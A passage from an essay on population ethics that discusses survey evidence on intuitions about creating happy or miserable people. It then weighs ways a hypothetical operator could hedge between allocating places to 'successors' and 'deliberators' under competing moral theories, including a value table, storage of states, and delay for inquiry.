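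A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the research, worried that participants might have counted benefits to parents and society as well as to the new person. The worry is reasonable, but the happy person got the highest rating in the empty world, which has no parents or society. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the reviewer Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the result because he expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. The experiments with larger groups suggest that he is right. A second reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), thought the experiments were well designed but that their utilitarian framing left out much of what makes human lives go well.

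Participants also tended to prefer a world of 1,000 people in the worst possible misery plus 1,000 in slightly less misery to a world with only the first group, apparently because the average was higher. But when the researchers asked in general terms, participants said that adding miserable people was bad. It would be a mistake to treat such answers as votes on which theory is true, or to turn Spears's 46% into a 46% credence.

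The surveys weaken one argument for neutrality, which is that it is common sense. If the operator gave an indifferent theory 90% credence only for that reason, she should probably give it less. But the questions were mostly about which world is better, so participants could think a happy life improves the world and still think nobody has to create one.

### Three ways to hedge

The operator could try to limit how badly things go if she has chosen the wrong theory. If there is room for only 10 billion people, she could reserve 10% of the places for deliberators, which would give 9 billion successors at 80 and 1 billion deliberators at 60. The last two rows of the table use the simplified formula from the discussion of MacAskill's theory, in which similar lives add less value.

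| Theory | Successors only | With 10% of places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 800 billion | 780 billion |
| Average view | 80 | 78 |
| Critical level of 70 | 100 billion | 80 billion |
| Similar lives add less, and the groups are completely different | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Similar lives add less, and the groups are the same kind | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On the total view, the hedge loses 20 billion units, or 2.5%. The first three theories give no reason to accept this loss because, on all three, a successor is better in every place. Someone who values variety should gladly accept it, as long as the deliberators are different enough. Someone who cares how much of our own history the future carries on might gladly accept it too.

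If the operator has 10% credence in a theory that favours the deliberators, bargaining supports splitting the places, since that theory's representative would control 10% of them. Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually doesn't support a split, because if every place given to a deliberator has the same expected value, then either all the places should go to deliberators or none should. A split makes sense only if the first few deliberators add more value than later ones, as they do when variety matters.

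If the deliberators already exist, reserving 10% of the places would still mean stopping 9 billion people. Storing everyone's state is a better hedge. Suppose storage uses 0.1% of the resources that would otherwise support the successors, a loss of 0.8 billion units on the total view. If somebody later wakes the deliberators and there is room for them, they regain 360 billion units, so storage is worthwhile if the chance of waking them is more than about 0.2%. Critical-level views also favor storage, because they subtract the critical level only once for each life, and these lives have already begun. So do person-affecting views that count everyone who exists. If nobody has run the deliberators, keeping a copy of the program takes very few resources, but it protects nobody and only preserves the chance to create them later.

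With room for 20 billion, the operator could also create the successors now and leave the other places empty while she thinks. In the second mixture, she would leave the deliberators out if she had to decide today. But suppose that a ten-year inquiry would certainly reveal which theory is right, and that each year of delay takes 0.6 units from each deliberator's life. The total view has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is, adding the deliberators after the inquiry would still be worth 540 billion units. The inquiry therefore has an expected value of 54 billion units. If it had only a 5% chance of settling the question, it would still be worth 2.7 billion.

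As Greaves and Ord note, doing nothing is also an action, and an operator who keeps the places empty forever has in effect chosen "successors only". She can end a delay whenever she likes, though, but she can't undo the creation of 10 billion people without stopping them. Delay makes less sense if there is room for only 10 billion and nobody has run the deliberators. Each year without the successors would then mean a loss of 8 billion units on the total view, and the total, average and critical-level views already imply that the successors should have the places.
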